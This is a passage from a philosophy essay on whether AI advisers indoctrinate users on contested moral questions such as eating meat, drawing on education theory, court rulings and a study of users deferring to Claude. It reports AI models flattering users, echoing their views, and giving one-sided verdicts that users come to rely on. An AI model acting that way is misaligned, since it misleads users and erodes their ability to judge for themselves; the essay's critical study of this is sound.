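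Clayton's rule is also hard to apply to eating meat. If vegetarianism is an ideal of the good life, the rule forbids vegetarian parents to enrol their daughter in it. But Clayton accepts that what we owe to others limits what parents may do for their own child. If animals are among those others, refusing to serve meat is more like forbidding theft. Parents cannot tell whether vegetarianism is an ideal of the good life or a duty to others until they have partly answered the moral question about meat.

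### What is left for adults

The woman who asked an AI adviser about meat can already exercise her rights, so nobody holds them in trust for her. *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003) claims that adults' rights mainly protect their choices, while young children's rights protect their interests, and that rights protecting choices gradually replace those protecting interests as a child matures. *Special Agents* observes that the authority parents routinely have over children would be oppressive if applied to adults. An adviser that hid good arguments from the woman to keep her options open would be treating her like a child.

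The woman is competent now, and if she decides to marry or to give up meat for good, the chance that she will regret it gives nobody else the authority to decide for her. Someone might argue that she is to herself at sixty as a child is to the adult she will become, so the developer could claim to be protecting the older woman from the younger one. Millum's pen example works as he intended against this argument.

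Adults might have a different right that gives them similar protection. The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi has proposed a right to "revelatory autonomy", based on the value of making oneself who one is. It concerns choices that may change a person deeply, such as whether to have a child. *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* objects that he says only that the right is highly plausible and does not show that it exists. According to *Don't Tell Me to Change*, he also leaves it unclear what kind of right it is. Even if adults have this right, it would rarely count against an AI adviser. Giving up meat is not usually that kind of choice, and someone who offers the woman reasons has not taken the choice away from her.

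A stronger candidate is the woman's interest in being able to revise her values, which she shares with children and never outgrows. She has this interest whatever her values are. A committed vegan and a committed meat-eater both have reason to want to notice if they are mistaken. Either may also face a situation that their present values did not prepare them for, such as caring for a sick child who can digest very little.

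Unlike a child, an adult can choose to give up part of this protection. A nun who vows obedience accepts that she will not reconsider every instruction, and nobody has wronged her if she understood the vow. Persuading an adult does not in itself damage her interest in an open future, but closing her mind does. An adviser might also damage that interest more slowly, if she hands over so many judgements to the adviser that she becomes unable to make them herself.

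Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* develops this second worry from Adam Smith, who thought that people learn to judge their own conduct by imagining how an impartial observer would see it. The essay warns that people who ask a chatbot instead may lose the ability to form moral judgements themselves, even if they can still receive them. It compares this to sending someone else to the gym in the hope of getting stronger. The comparison is plausible but not evidence, and people may still get enough practice at moral judgement from the decisions they never mention to a chatbot.

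### What people hand over to an AI

To find out whether adults lose this ability, we first need to know how often they hand over their value judgements. *Who's in Charge?*, the January 2026 study of real conversations with Claude, gives the best estimate so far. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic. The study started with 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest, so nobody had to read users' messages.

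The model rated three risks. The user might come to believe something false, might let Claude make her value judgements, or might let it take decisions and actions that should express her values. This is how the researchers' four levels work for value judgements:

| Level | What happens in the conversation |
|---|---|
| None | Claude helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives |
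| Mild | She occasionally asks for its opinion but keeps the final say |
| Moderate | She regularly lets it decide what is right or wrong, for example whether she is a good person |
| Severe | She systematically leaves moral judgement to it, and may say that she trusts only its guidance |

The woman's single question about meat would probably count as mild, though the answer's confident verdict might push the rating up.

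Severe ratings for value judgements were rare, at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have between 10,000 and 100,000 such conversations daily if its users behaved like Claude's. The researchers examined 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe ratings for this risk, about one in 190 of the original sample. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating for at least one of the three risks, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software.

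Most of the judgements users left to Claude were about other people, such as whether a boyfriend was manipulative or who was to blame for a quarrel. Claude often gave a verdict. Users had nearly always asked for it, and they seldom disputed it.

In separate data from users who gave feedback on their conversations, users approved of the conversations rated moderate or severe more often than average. Adults may simply like being told what to think, and they are entitled to ask for it. But developers also use people's preferences in training, and a model trained to win approval may learn to give verdicts. The share of conversations rated moderate or severe also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, and the kinds of users giving feedback may have changed.

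#### What the ratings leave out

These figures measure the risk of harm rather than actual harm. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user writing that she regretted sending a message Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, but no case of a distorted value judgement. This is only slightly reassuring, because a case was counted only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. This method would miss anyone whose values had drifted without her noticing, and probably anyone who realised it a year later.

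The ratings are approximate. In a test, over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A rater who called every conversation "mild" would meet it unless the human had chosen "severe".

The study also measures something slightly different from the interest in revising one's values. It counts value judgements as distorted if they are not true to the user's own values, and it takes the view that each person must discover those values for herself. Suppose a man cares only about money and an adviser helps him make more of it. His judgements are true to his values, but he may be unable to ask whether money deserves so much of his life. The study is explicitly about what happens to people in a given situation, not about whether their capacities have shrunk.

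We know that some people hand over value judgements to AI, but not whether this makes them worse at judging. Some users could not decide whether to shower or eat first without asking Claude. These users are the most likely to have lost some of their ability to judge, but they may have turned to Claude because they were already struggling. Only a study that followed people for months could separate the two explanations.

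#### Belief offloading

In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) offer a theory, without data, of how one AI answer could become part of a person's lasting outlook. By their definition, someone offloads a belief when she adopts it partly because of what an AI told her, reasons from it or acts on it, and keeps doing so over time. In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks where to buy groceries, and the AI suggests Waitrose, a rather posh supermarket. After some months of shopping there, she seems posh to other people and to herself, although her own values would have led her to the cheaper ALDI.

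They add that beliefs are connected, so changing a central one can alter many others. If the woman accepts that an animal's suffering matters more than her dinner, she may soon change her opinions about zoos, leather shoes and her uncle's work as a butcher, even though the adviser mentioned none of these.

The definition is too broad to test whether something has gone wrong. The woman meets all three conditions if the argument persuaded her, she stopped buying meat and she still buys none a year later.

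Guingrich and colleagues draw a more useful distinction between delegating and offloading. A person delegates when she has an AI collect the arguments about eating meat and then makes up her own mind. She offloads when she believes the conclusion mainly because the AI endorsed it, or keeps believing it only as long as the AI endorses it. She may even let the AI decide when she should change her mind, which is where her interest in revising her own values is most clearly at stake.

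Suppose the developer releases a new version of the model, and it tells the woman that there is nothing wrong with eating animals that have lived well. If she asks what has changed and compares the two arguments, she is still in charge of her values. If she buys a chicken that evening only because the answer is different, her values are still open to revision, but the revision isn't hers. Her deference differs from that of someone who takes a friend's word once on a moral question, because she has made no judgement about when the adviser deserves to be believed.

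Guingrich and colleagues call the long-term danger "value drift", in which people come to hold moral positions they neither chose nor examined. Everyone already holds some such positions, absorbed from parents and neighbours. An adult has grounds to complain about an AI adviser if it makes these positions harder for her to examine, for example by giving her verdicts that discourage further questions.

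### A child's claim and an adult's

Feinberg's argument, in the version that protects people's ability to revise their values, applies in full to children who use AI. A companion app could damage this ability while a nine-year-old is still developing it, and she is too young to accept that risk for herself. The Cosmos Institute essay describes a small boy who asks why he can't take his friend's toy if the friend has two. A chatbot could explain property and fairness better than his father can, but the father thinks that he and his son both learn from his clumsy attempt. A child who always received a polished answer might miss some of that learning, although a chatbot could also ask him how he would feel if he were the friend.

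A developer also has less freedom than parents to shape children's values. People who reject Clayton's rule often think families have a special claim to share their way of life with their children, but a company has no such claim on other people's children. The company should not enrol them in a creed, even if their parents may. A Catholic family that chooses a Catholic tutoring app is a harder case, because the parents are using the company for something they could do themselves. Even then, the app should not teach their daughter that asking questions is a betrayal.

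An AI can still tell a child that cruelty is wrong, or explain why some people do not eat meat. If the child is fourteen, the developer must also respect the choices she can already make. Douglas thought that Barbara was old enough at fifteen to be heard, and Millum agrees that a child's developing autonomy deserves some respect. Refusing to discuss vegetarianism with a fourteen-year-old until she is eighteen would do little to protect her future choices.

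The argument applies to adults only by analogy. An adult has the same interest in being able to revise her values, but she can decide how to protect it. She may decide that she has thought enough about food and will eat whatever her AI adviser recommends. Refusing to answer until she had reasoned the matter through would put another idea of a good life above hers. But to decide this freely, she needs to know what she is giving up and be able to go back to judging for herself. If a developer trains its model on users' approval and knows that users tend to approve of being given verdicts, it has good reason to check whether frequent users can still judge for themselves, and to tell them if they cannot.

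## Teaching citizens, and one adviser for very many people

A developer could change what a whole country thinks about meat even if it tested all its frequent users and found that every one of them could still judge for herself. If fair arguments caused the change, no single user would have much reason to complain. Political philosophers have long faced a similar problem with state schools. A government that sets the curriculum influences the values of nearly all its future citizens, who will later choose the government.

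### What a democracy may teach

In *Democratic Education* (1987), the American philosopher Amy Gutmann argued that a democracy may deliberately teach children the virtues it needs to continue, such as toleration and the ability to argue about what the government should do. She called this "conscious social reproduction". In her view, children are future citizens as well as members of families, so parents, citizens and professional educators have to share authority over schools, and neither parents nor teachers can veto this teaching. She would let the majority make choices that she thought unwise.

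But she set two limits on it. Under her principle of non-repression, nobody may use schools to stifle rational discussion of rival ideas about the good life and the good society. Under her principle of non-discrimination, schools may not exclude any child capable of learning. A school board could therefore add a unit on farm animals to the biology course or leave it out, but it could not forbid pupils to read the case for or against eating meat. Gutmann derived these limits from democracy itself, because a majority that silenced one side would take away the next generation's power to reconsider the question.

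William Galston thought this kind of schooling asked too much. He argued in 1989 that liberal freedom includes the right to live an unexamined life. The state may teach children to obey the law and tolerate their neighbours, but toleration does not require doubt. A farmer may be certain that God gave people animals to eat and still leave the vegan next door in peace. On Galston's view, the school should teach the farmer's son to leave the vegan in peace too, but should not try to make him doubt his father's beliefs.

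Galston also wanted people to be able to leave the communities they grow up in, which is hard to reconcile with this. The son can hardly leave farming for another life if he has never learned what other lives are like. Still, Galston could accept teaching children how other people live without also training them to doubt their parents.

Harry Brighouse raised a different problem in "Civic Education and Liberal Legitimacy" (1998). Liberals usually hold that a government is legitimate only if its citizens freely consent to it, or at least could. A government that has used its schools to make citizens loyal may still deserve to rule, but it cannot cite their consent as evidence of this, because it partly produced that consent.

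Brighouse still thought schools could teach civic values if they also equipped pupils to criticise those values and the government that promotes them. He also distinguished giving children the skills to be autonomous from urging them to use those skills. On his view, a school should teach the farmer's son how to examine his way of life and let him decide whether to do so. This is a reasonable compromise with Galston, although some parents will reply that a boy who has learned to question his father's beliefs cannot easily go back to taking them for granted.

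### What courts require of schools

Judges have had to turn arguments like these into rules. In 1970 Denmark made sex education part of ordinary lessons in its state schools, so parents could no longer withdraw their children from it. Some Christian parents complained under the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires states to respect parents' "religious and philosophical convictions" in education. In *Kjeldsen* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against them by six votes to one.

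The court said that a state may teach things that touch on religion or morality, because nearly every subject does and schools could not function if parents could object each time. But the state must convey information in an "objective, critical and pluralistic manner", and may not pursue "an aim of indoctrination". The court found that the Danish lessons met this standard. They contained moral judgements, for instance that abortions and births outside marriage were too frequent, but the court considered these very general. The lessons did not promote any particular kind of sexual behaviour, and parents could still advise their children at home or send them to private schools that the state heavily subsidised.

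Mawhinney (2025), in *Compulsory curricula and human rights*, traces the parents' right to the delegates who drafted it after the Second World War. Several came from countries that had lived under Fascism or Nazism, and they wanted to stop any state from again monopolising the upbringing of the young. She doubts that the test from *Kjeldsen* is enough to settle disputes about compulsory lessons. People disagree about what counts as objective, so parents who lose may conclude that the authorities have ignored them. The test also focuses on parents and neglects children's rights. She wants courts to admit more readily that compulsory lessons interfere with parents' rights, and then to ask whether children's rights justify the interference.

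#### A grace at snack time

The UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of an application by JR87 and another* (2025) concerned a girl who attended a state-funded primary school in Northern Ireland between the ages of four and seven. Her parents, who were broadly humanist, noticed that she had come to believe God made the world and that she was repeating a grace she had learned at school. The school followed an official syllabus drafted by representatives of the four main churches. The syllabus included nothing about other religions or non-religious outlooks for children up to the age of eleven. Under it, teachers were to help the youngest pupils appreciate that praying is a way of talking to God.

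The lower courts had already found that this teaching failed the test of being objective, critical and pluralistic, and the Supreme Court did not reopen the question. All five judges rejected the government's argument that there was no breach unless the state had aimed to indoctrinate. They held that teaching that fails the test is indoctrination, and that families would have no remedy for a real wrong if they first had to prove the state's aim. In effect, the court refused to apply the intention criterion as Hare and White understood it.

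The parents could have withdrawn their daughter from religious lessons and assemblies, but the court did not accept that this answered their complaint. She would have been the only one of some 250 to 275 children to miss them, which might have marked her out among her classmates. Her parents would also have had to negotiate with the school about what she should do instead, and might have felt compelled to reveal their beliefs.

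The judges used "indoctrination" as a neutral synonym for evangelism, which they considered entirely proper in a church or a family. They also accepted that schools may teach mainly about Christianity. Sandberg (2025), in *Religious Education in Northern Ireland*, calls the judgment important but narrower and more technical than the headlines suggested. Law & Religion UK's *Religious education and collective worship in Northern Ireland schools* reports that the Northern Ireland government responded by commissioning a review. The court did not ask whether the girl could still change her mind about God. She may well have been open to doing so, in which case the school indoctrinated her under the legal definition but not under the outcome criterion.

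#### Uncle Bobby's wedding

The US Supreme Court case *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025) arose after a Maryland school board approved five storybooks with gay or transgender characters for its elementary schools. In one, a girl called Chloe worries that she will see less of her favourite uncle when he marries his boyfriend, but ends up delighted at the wedding. The board at first let parents withdraw their children from these lessons, but later stopped, saying that the growing number of requests was disrupting classes. Muslim, Catholic and other religious parents sued.

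The court voted six to three to order the board to warn the parents before using the books and to let them withdraw their children while the case continued. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that the books were "unmistakably normative" because they presented some values as worth celebrating and contrary values as wrong. He reasoned that young children tend to accept a teacher's moral message without question, so lessons with the books would put them under "pressure to conform". He relied on the court's 1972 ruling in favour of the Amish parents. He also said courts might judge lessons for high school students differently, since older pupils can see that a practice may be popular without being right.

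Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered that being exposed to an idea is not the same as being coerced into accepting it. The board had told teachers that no pupil needed to change how they felt about sexuality, and suggested telling a child with religious objections that people can disagree and still show respect. She feared that schools would drop any book likely to bring objections, since many cannot afford to go to court or keep track of which pupils have to leave the room. The majority fairly pointed out that the board had also encouraged teachers to correct children who disagreed, and that in another of the books a mother corrects a boy who doubts that his sibling can become a boy. But Sotomayor's fear about what schools will do is reasonable whichever side was right about these books.

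The American ruling protects religious exercise, whereas European law also protects some philosophical convictions. Suppose a state school reads seven-year-olds a story in which a village happily gives up meat and a boy learns that wanting it was unkind. A ranching family with no religious objection could not rely on the American ruling, but in Europe it might succeed if its convictions were serious and coherent enough to count as philosophical. The American court also granted an opt-out as the remedy, whereas the British court held that being able to opt out did not remedy the problem.

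Neither ruling covers the woman who asked about meat, because she is an adult and a private company runs her adviser. The European rule covers everything a state does in education, so it would probably apply if a state school had its pupils use an AI tutor. It is also a useful moral standard for cases it doesn't legally cover. The adviser's claims about farms were reasonably objective, because the woman could check them. But the adviser gave her one view and none of the objections, so its answer was neither critical nor pluralistic.

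### When no single teacher is responsible

Several influences led the girl in Northern Ireland to Christianity: the syllabus, school assemblies, a teacher who said grace, and visiting speakers who were all Christian. Any one of these might have had little effect if the others had promoted different views.

Rebecca Taylor's 2017 account of indoctrination fits situations like this. She accepts the outcome criterion but objects to describing indoctrination as something one person does to another. Parents, teachers, textbook writers and officials all have authority over what a child learns. Each may contribute a little, so that the system closes the child's mind even though no one in it would have done so alone. Suppose a boy's reading book shows only happy cows, his father laughs at vegetarians, and his teacher avoids discussing meat because it upsets people. No one here is an indoctrinator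 in Hare's sense, but the boy may grow up unable to take seriously the question of whether to eat meat.

This can happen without anyone planning it. *Liberal Education's Antidote to Indoctrination* (Cambre, 2025), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, retells a story from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's time in a Soviet prison. Solzhenitsyn had dismissed a prayer by President Roosevelt as hypocrisy, and another prisoner asked why a politician might not sincerely believe in God. Solzhenitsyn realised that he had never thought about it and had only been repeating an idea that others had put into his head.

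The Soviet state intended this result, but Cambre argues that social pressure can have a similar effect in a free country. She draws on Alexis de Tocqueville, who thought that nineteenth-century Americans deferred to the majority because they saw one another as equals and feared being shunned. Most of her modern examples are things the American right often criticises. But she also warns that schools which teach love of God and country can become echo chambers, and the pressure to conform does not depend on which opinion the majority holds.

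In an essay for the Blog of the APA, Pavel calls system-based accounts more promising than the alternatives but doubts that anyone could apply them, because we would have to find out what each pupil hears at home and in the neighbourhood. The same lesson might indoctrinate one child and not the next. A lesson in favour of vegetarianism would affect the boy with the reading book differently from a girl whose parents had never let her meet anyone who eats meat.

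This is a serious difficulty for a teacher who wants to know whether she has indoctrinated a particular child. It matters less to someone setting policy for many people, who can find out which views most of them seldom hear. If nearly every source in a town leaves out the same argument, the school has good reason to include it, even if a few pupils have already heard it.

#### Asking a second chatbot

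Taylor's account matters for AI because people may think they can check one assistant against another. If the woman doubts what her adviser told her about meat, she can ask a competitor's model the same question. This is a real check only if the two models could easily have disagreed. Otherwise she is like someone who reads the same agency report in three newspapers and still has only one source for the story.

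There is some evidence that different assistants have similar moral leanings. The models that Kirgis compared differed from the American public in broadly similar directions. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all briefly shifted people's values the same way. All three had the same instructions, though, so the shift may have come from discussing a dilemma with any chatbot. Still, developers train their models on similar web text with similar methods, so the models' moral leanings are unlikely to be independent.

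On Taylor's account, the slightness of a model's lean is a weaker excuse if its developer knows that other assistants lean the same way, even if the developer says it cannot answer for its rivals. The developer would do better to make sure that its model gives the arguments the others tend to leave out. It should not train the model to defend eating meat just because the others condemn it, since that would replace one unexamined lean with another.

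### Nobody elected the developer

An elected school board has authority from voters to put a lesson about farm animals on the timetable. Voters who dislike the lesson can replace the board, parents can complain at its meetings, and a court can overrule it. The developer of the woman's adviser has no such authority. Its owners choose its managers, and the people whose values its model influences have no say. Many of those people live in countries where the company has no office.

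Users can switch to another assistant, but this is only a little like voting. Many people probably choose an assistant because it is good at drafting letters or fixing code, so staying with it doesn't show that they approve of how it discusses meat. Leaving also doesn't change the answers that everyone else gets, whereas voting out a school board changes the lesson for the whole district.

The developer may reply that it needs no mandate, since novelists and priests have none and anyone in a free society may argue without permission that eating meat is wrong. This is largely right. Gutmann required democratic authority over schools because they teach children compulsorily and in the public's name, and the woman's adviser does neither. So the lack of a mandate does not by itself make the answer wrongful, but it does deprive the developer of a defence. A school board can defend a disputed lesson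 by saying that the community chose it through a fair procedure. The developer has to defend a disputed answer on its merits, which will be hard if reason leaves the question open.

A government could provide a mandate by approving a list of moral answers for every assistant to give, but Brighouse's problem would return in a worse form, because the government would be influencing adults' opinions on the questions by which they judge it. The demands that some governments already make of AI give no reason to expect restraint. Surveying the public and training a model to follow the majority would not give a developer the power to suppress the other side, since Gutmann denies that power even to an elected majority.

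Brighouse's argument also applies to developers. Suppose a company trains its model to give firm verdicts on moral questions, and after two years its users say they like them. The company cites this as proof that it is giving people what they want, but the users may have come to want firm verdicts because the model kept giving them. The company would then have partly produced the approval it cites, just as schools that teach loyalty partly produce the loyalty of citizens. To find out whether people want firm verdicts without that influence, the company would have to ask people who have not spent two years with its model.

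Galston would worry about a different kind of company, one that tries so hard to avoid preaching about meat that it urges users to examine their values instead. A cattle farmer asks its assistant how long to roast a joint of beef. The assistant tells him, then adds that many people are rethinking their relationship with meat and that he may like to reflect on his values. One such remark does no harm, but if it came with every recipe, the company would be pressing on him an ideal of life that he may not share and did not ask about. The case is different if he asks whether eating meat is wrong, because he has then begun the examination himself.

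In the Northern Ireland ruling, the UK Supreme Court held that the authorities have a duty to inspect religious teaching and to act if they find indoctrination. The education department had never inspected it at the girl's school, and admitted that it did not know what individual schools were doing. A developer that has never measured how its model affects people's moral opinions is in a similar position. Snook's definition gave the developer a reason not to measure this, but the court's approach removes that reason, because the court counted the department's ignorance against it.

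### A small nudge to a hundred million people

The effect of a nudge on one person can be too small to notice and still matter a good deal across a population. Suppose that 100 million adults rate how wrong it is to eat meat, from 0 to 100. Their ratings form a bell curve around an average of 50, with a standard deviation of 20 points, so 50 million people are above the midpoint. All of them then use an adviser that raises each rating by 2 points, which is a tenth of a standard deviation. The new average is 52, and the midpoint is now

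(50 − 52) ÷ 20 = −0.1

standard deviations from it. About 54 per cent of a bell curve lies above that point. Four million more people now think eating meat is more wrong than not, enough to decide a close referendum on factory farming.

A nudge of this size is much smaller than the differences that *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* found two weeks after long discussions with a chatbot. But the example assumes that everyone uses the adviser and that the effect lasts. If only one person in ten used it, about 400,000 would cross the midpoint. People would also still hear from farmers, friends and advertisers, who might shift their views back.

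Four million people changing their minds is also not bad in itself. If the adviser gave them good reasons, the country may have learned something. But scale makes mistakes more dangerous. Forty thousand teachers each have their own prejudices about meat, and many of these cancel out. If one adviser replaces the teachers, its prejudice pushes everyone in the same direction.

#### Losing the extremes

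An adviser can also change a population without moving the average. Suppose it gives everyone the same moderate answer about meat, and each person moves a tenth of the way towards 50. Someone at 95 drops to 90.5, and someone at 5 rises to 9.5. The average is still 50, so a survey that reported only the average would not show the change. But the standard deviation falls from 20 to 18, and the number of people with ratings below 10 or above 90 falls from about 4.6 million to 2.6 million.

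Some of the lost opinions will have been foolish, but people who are right before everyone else usually look extreme at the time, as the early opponents of slavery did. John Stuart Mill feared in *On Liberty* (1859) that a general state education would end up "moulding people to be exactly like one another". He thought even people with correct opinions need opponents, because otherwise they forget the reasons for what they believe.

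The Hong Kong experiment by Teng and colleagues, in which a chatbot argued against whichever way each person leaned, gives a rough measure of such narrowing. On the published averages, the gap between the harsh and the mild ratings fell from 4.3 points on a nine-point scale before the conversations to 2.5 immediately afterwards and to 2.1, about half the original gap, two weeks later.

This overstates what an ordinary assistant would do, because the chatbot had instructions to persuade, and regression to the mean would have narrowed the gap somewhat anyway. The result suggests that a chatbot can bring people's moral judgements closer together, but it isn't evidence that commercial chatbots are doing so.

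Other evidence points the opposite way. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* warns that modest shifts could accumulate until they change how moral views are distributed in a population. But in its first experiment, the rule-based and utilitarian chatbots drove two similar groups apart. If assistants differed in moral outlook, and people divided themselves among them, moral opinion might become more varied or more polarised.

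Assistants also tend to shift towards whatever view the user states, as Tennant and colleagues found, so a committed vegan and a committed meat-eater may each come away more confident. This would preserve their disagreement, though for a poor reason. Narrowing seems most likely when people ask about something they have not yet thought about, since they give the model no view to agree with and may all get much the same answer. Researchers could test for narrowing by putting the same moral questions to regular users and similar non-users every year, and comparing the spread of each group's answers as well as the average.

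### Books, churches and broadcasters

Books, churches and television stations have long reached millions of people, and few of us think a bestselling author indoctrinates a nation. A church may teach hundreds of millions the same moral doctrines every week, with more authority than any chatbot. Someone could fairly ask why an AI developer should worry about scale if a bishop doesn't have to.

Part of the answer is that the public can see what a book or a sermon contains. Everyone who buys a book against meat gets the same text, so a farmer can read it and publish a reply. The woman's adviser wrote its answer for her alone. A critic who asks the same question may get a different answer, and would have to collect thousands of answers to show that they leaned one way. People also know roughly what to expect from a bishop because they go to him for his church's teaching, whereas many people consult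 an assistant because they think it is impartial.

An assistant also covers far more of life than most authors or broadcasters do. The same model may advise a person about eating meat, her marriage and her mother's care home, each time when she is about to make a decision. Some churches have had this kind of influence, particularly in villages where the priest was also the schoolmaster. Liberals have worried most about churches in such places, so the comparison does little to reassure us about AI.

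Democracies have also sometimes regulated broadcasters. From 1949 to 1987, American regulators required radio and television stations to cover controversial public issues and include contrasting views. The Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1969, largely because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted to broadcast. British law still requires broadcasters to treat political controversies with due impartiality. Democracies have not imposed similar duties on novelists, since anyone may write a novel.

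Assistants resemble broadcasters in this respect to the extent that they are few and alike. Anyone with suitable equipment can run an open model, so there is no fixed limit on the number of assistants like the one that frequencies place on broadcasters. But very few companies can afford to build the most capable models, and most people use one of a handful of products. If those products differed as much as books do, the objection would be strong, and a developer could more justifiably let its model take sides, provided that it told people which side.

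The broadcasting rule also shows how a duty of balance can go wrong. American regulators abandoned it partly because they had concluded that stations were avoiding controversial subjects so that they wouldn't have to air opposing views. Sotomayor expects schools to react similarly to *Mahmoud*. A developer that feared complaints from both vegans and cattle farmers could train its model to change the subject whenever anyone asked about meat. The woman would then avoid a one-sided verdict but get no help with her question.

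## Ways of teaching contested questions that an AI could copy

When reasonable people disagree on a moral question, a teacher can avoid preaching without changing the subject. Teachers have tried several ways of doing this since the 1960s, and an AI adviser could use any of them to answer the woman who asked about meat.

### Values clarification

The American educationists Louis Raths, Merrill Harmin and Sidney Simon set out the method of values clarification in *Values and Teaching* (1966). They thought many young people were confused about what they valued, and that teachers should help them work it out instead of supplying the values. By their definition, a person has a value only if she has chosen it freely, from alternatives, after thinking about the consequences. She must also be glad of it, be willing to affirm it in public, and act on it more than once. In one popular exercise, pupils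 listed twenty things they loved to do, then marked the ones that cost money or that they did alone. The teacher asked questions but didn't say which answers were better.

In a conversation from the book, a pupil asks if the class can now decide for themselves whether to be honest in tests. The teacher replies that they can decide what to value, but that tests in that classroom will be honest anyway. The teacher plainly thinks honesty is more than a personal preference, but the method gives the teacher no way to explain why.

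Critics called the method relativist. Supporters could answer that asking a boy what he values doesn't imply that all values are equally good. But a boy who never hears a teacher defend one answer against another may well draw that conclusion, as Baker suspected. The method was popular in American schools in the 1970s and then lost favour. Alan Lockwood's 1978 research review found little evidence that it changed pupils' values. Howard Kirschenbaum, one of its best-known supporters, later recommended combining it with direct teaching of values such as honesty.

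An adviser that copied this method might answer the woman like this:

> What matters most to you when you choose what to eat: the animals, your health, the cost, or sharing meals with your family? Would you still put it first if that meant changing what you cook?

These questions are useful if she is unsure what she cares about, but she risks hearing only her own opinion back. If she says that family meals come first, the adviser has no reason to mention hens. A chatbot is more likely than a teacher to echo her in this way. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* cites research in which 11 leading models agreed with users about 50 per cent more often than people did, and users trusted the flattering replies more. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* cites evidence that affirming chatbots made users more confident in their beliefs and less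 willing to repair their quarrels.

### The neutral chair

In Britain, Lawrence Stenhouse directed the Humanities Curriculum Project from 1967 to 1972. It was for pupils aged 14 to 16 of average ability or below, who discussed subjects such as war, poverty and relations between the sexes, using packs of material such as newspaper articles, poems and photographs. The teacher chaired the discussion. She could ask a pupil to explain a remark, introduce new evidence or protect someone who disagreed with the rest, but she couldn't promote her own view.

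Stenhouse wanted teachers to chair discussions neutrally because he thought their authority in the classroom was inescapable, so pupils would give their opinions more weight than their reasons deserved. The philosopher Mary Warnock objected in 1975 that a teacher who never draws a conclusion cannot show pupils how to draw one from evidence. Teachers also found it hard to stay neutral. The project's pack on race never reached schools in the ordinary way because the Schools Council, one of the project's sponsors, refused to publish it. Even a teacher who is strictly neutral about the evidence can depend on whoever selected it.

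An adviser can do something similar by laying out the positions, as Anthropic and OpenAI's published guidelines encourage on some contested questions:

> Some people think eating meat is wrong because most farm animals suffer and many of us can eat well without it. Others think it is acceptable if the animals lived well, or that people's needs come first. They disagree mainly about how much an animal's suffering and death matter.

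But the adviser has a harder job than Stenhouse's chair. In a classroom, the farmer's daughter and the vegetarian put their own cases, and the chair only has to let them speak. Alone with the woman, the adviser has to supply every position itself, so it also takes on the role of the pack's editor. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* warns that in counselling about pregnancy and abortion, apparently neutral language can frame the options or omit relevant ones. An answer can be accurate in every sentence and still push a patient towards one choice. The sample answer above leaves out the doubt about whether one shopper affects how many animals suffer, and a reader who had never heard of that doubt would not notice the omission.

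There is also Warnock's complaint. The woman may already know that people disagree about meat, which could be why she asked.

### Committed impartiality

The American educationist Thomas Kelly recommended a way round both problems in 1986. He distinguished four positions a teacher can take on controversial issues. She can keep them out of the classroom, press her own view on the class, chair a discussion without saying what she thinks, or say what she thinks and make sure the other views get a fair hearing. He called the last committed impartiality. A teacher who adopts it should also praise pupils who argue well against her, criticise her own view in front of the class, and be wary of pupils who merely repeat it.

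An adviser could answer in this way:

> I lean towards thinking factory-farmed meat is wrong, because the animals suffer a great deal and most people have alternatives. The best objections are that one shopper makes very little difference, and that my argument doesn't cover animals that have lived well. Where do you think my argument is weakest?

This way, the woman knows which way the adviser leans and can allow for it, and she hears the objections that the adviser in the original story left out. She also sees someone reach a conclusion while taking the other side seriously, which is what Warnock wanted.

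The model's stated view may still have too much influence. In the AdviceAI experiments, people moved towards a bare recommendation about as readily as towards one with good reasons, so the words "I lean towards" could have more effect than everything after them. Kelly's pupils also had months to learn that their teacher meant it when she invited criticism, whereas the woman has only one conversation. And if mentioning the Sunday roast first would have reversed the model's answer, the model has no settled view to disclose.

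Inviting users to attack an argument raises a further difficulty when the model tends to agree with them. Suppose the woman replies that animals eat each other, and the adviser praises the point and drops its argument. She will think she has defeated the argument, when a good teacher would have asked her whether the behaviour of animals shows how people should act. An adviser should therefore use this style only if developers have found that the model's view is steady and yields to good objections but not to bad ones. It would also help if the model gave the arguments first and its own view last, or only on request.

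### Directive teaching

Teachers never gave up directive teaching, and in the United States it became more popular again in the 1980s and 1990s under the name of character education, partly in reaction to values clarification. Hand defends it for standards that a teacher can soundly justify. The matching style for an adviser is simply to advise:

> Yes, it is wrong if you can easily eat well without it. Start by giving up factory-farmed chicken, and try beans or lentils in the dishes you already cook.

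The answer is clear and practical, but it claims more than anyone can show on this question. A user may also follow it without thinking. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study, military cadets received moral advice from either a robot or a human. One cadet explained a changed answer by saying that the adviser had asked for deaths to be minimised. Such shifts were temporary and also happened with human advisers, so machines have no special power here, but an adviser's request is a poor reason for a moral judgement about who should die.

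Directive answers are appropriate when the moral question is settled, as with the man who enjoys beating his dog, or when the user has already answered it for herself. If the woman has decided to eat less meat and asks where to begin, she needs the second sentence of the sample answer, and it would be tiresome to ask her to clarify her values again.

### Designs for a moral adviser

Philosophers were designing artificial moral advisers several years before ChatGPT appeared. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) reviews these designs and proposes a new one.

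#### An adviser with the user's values

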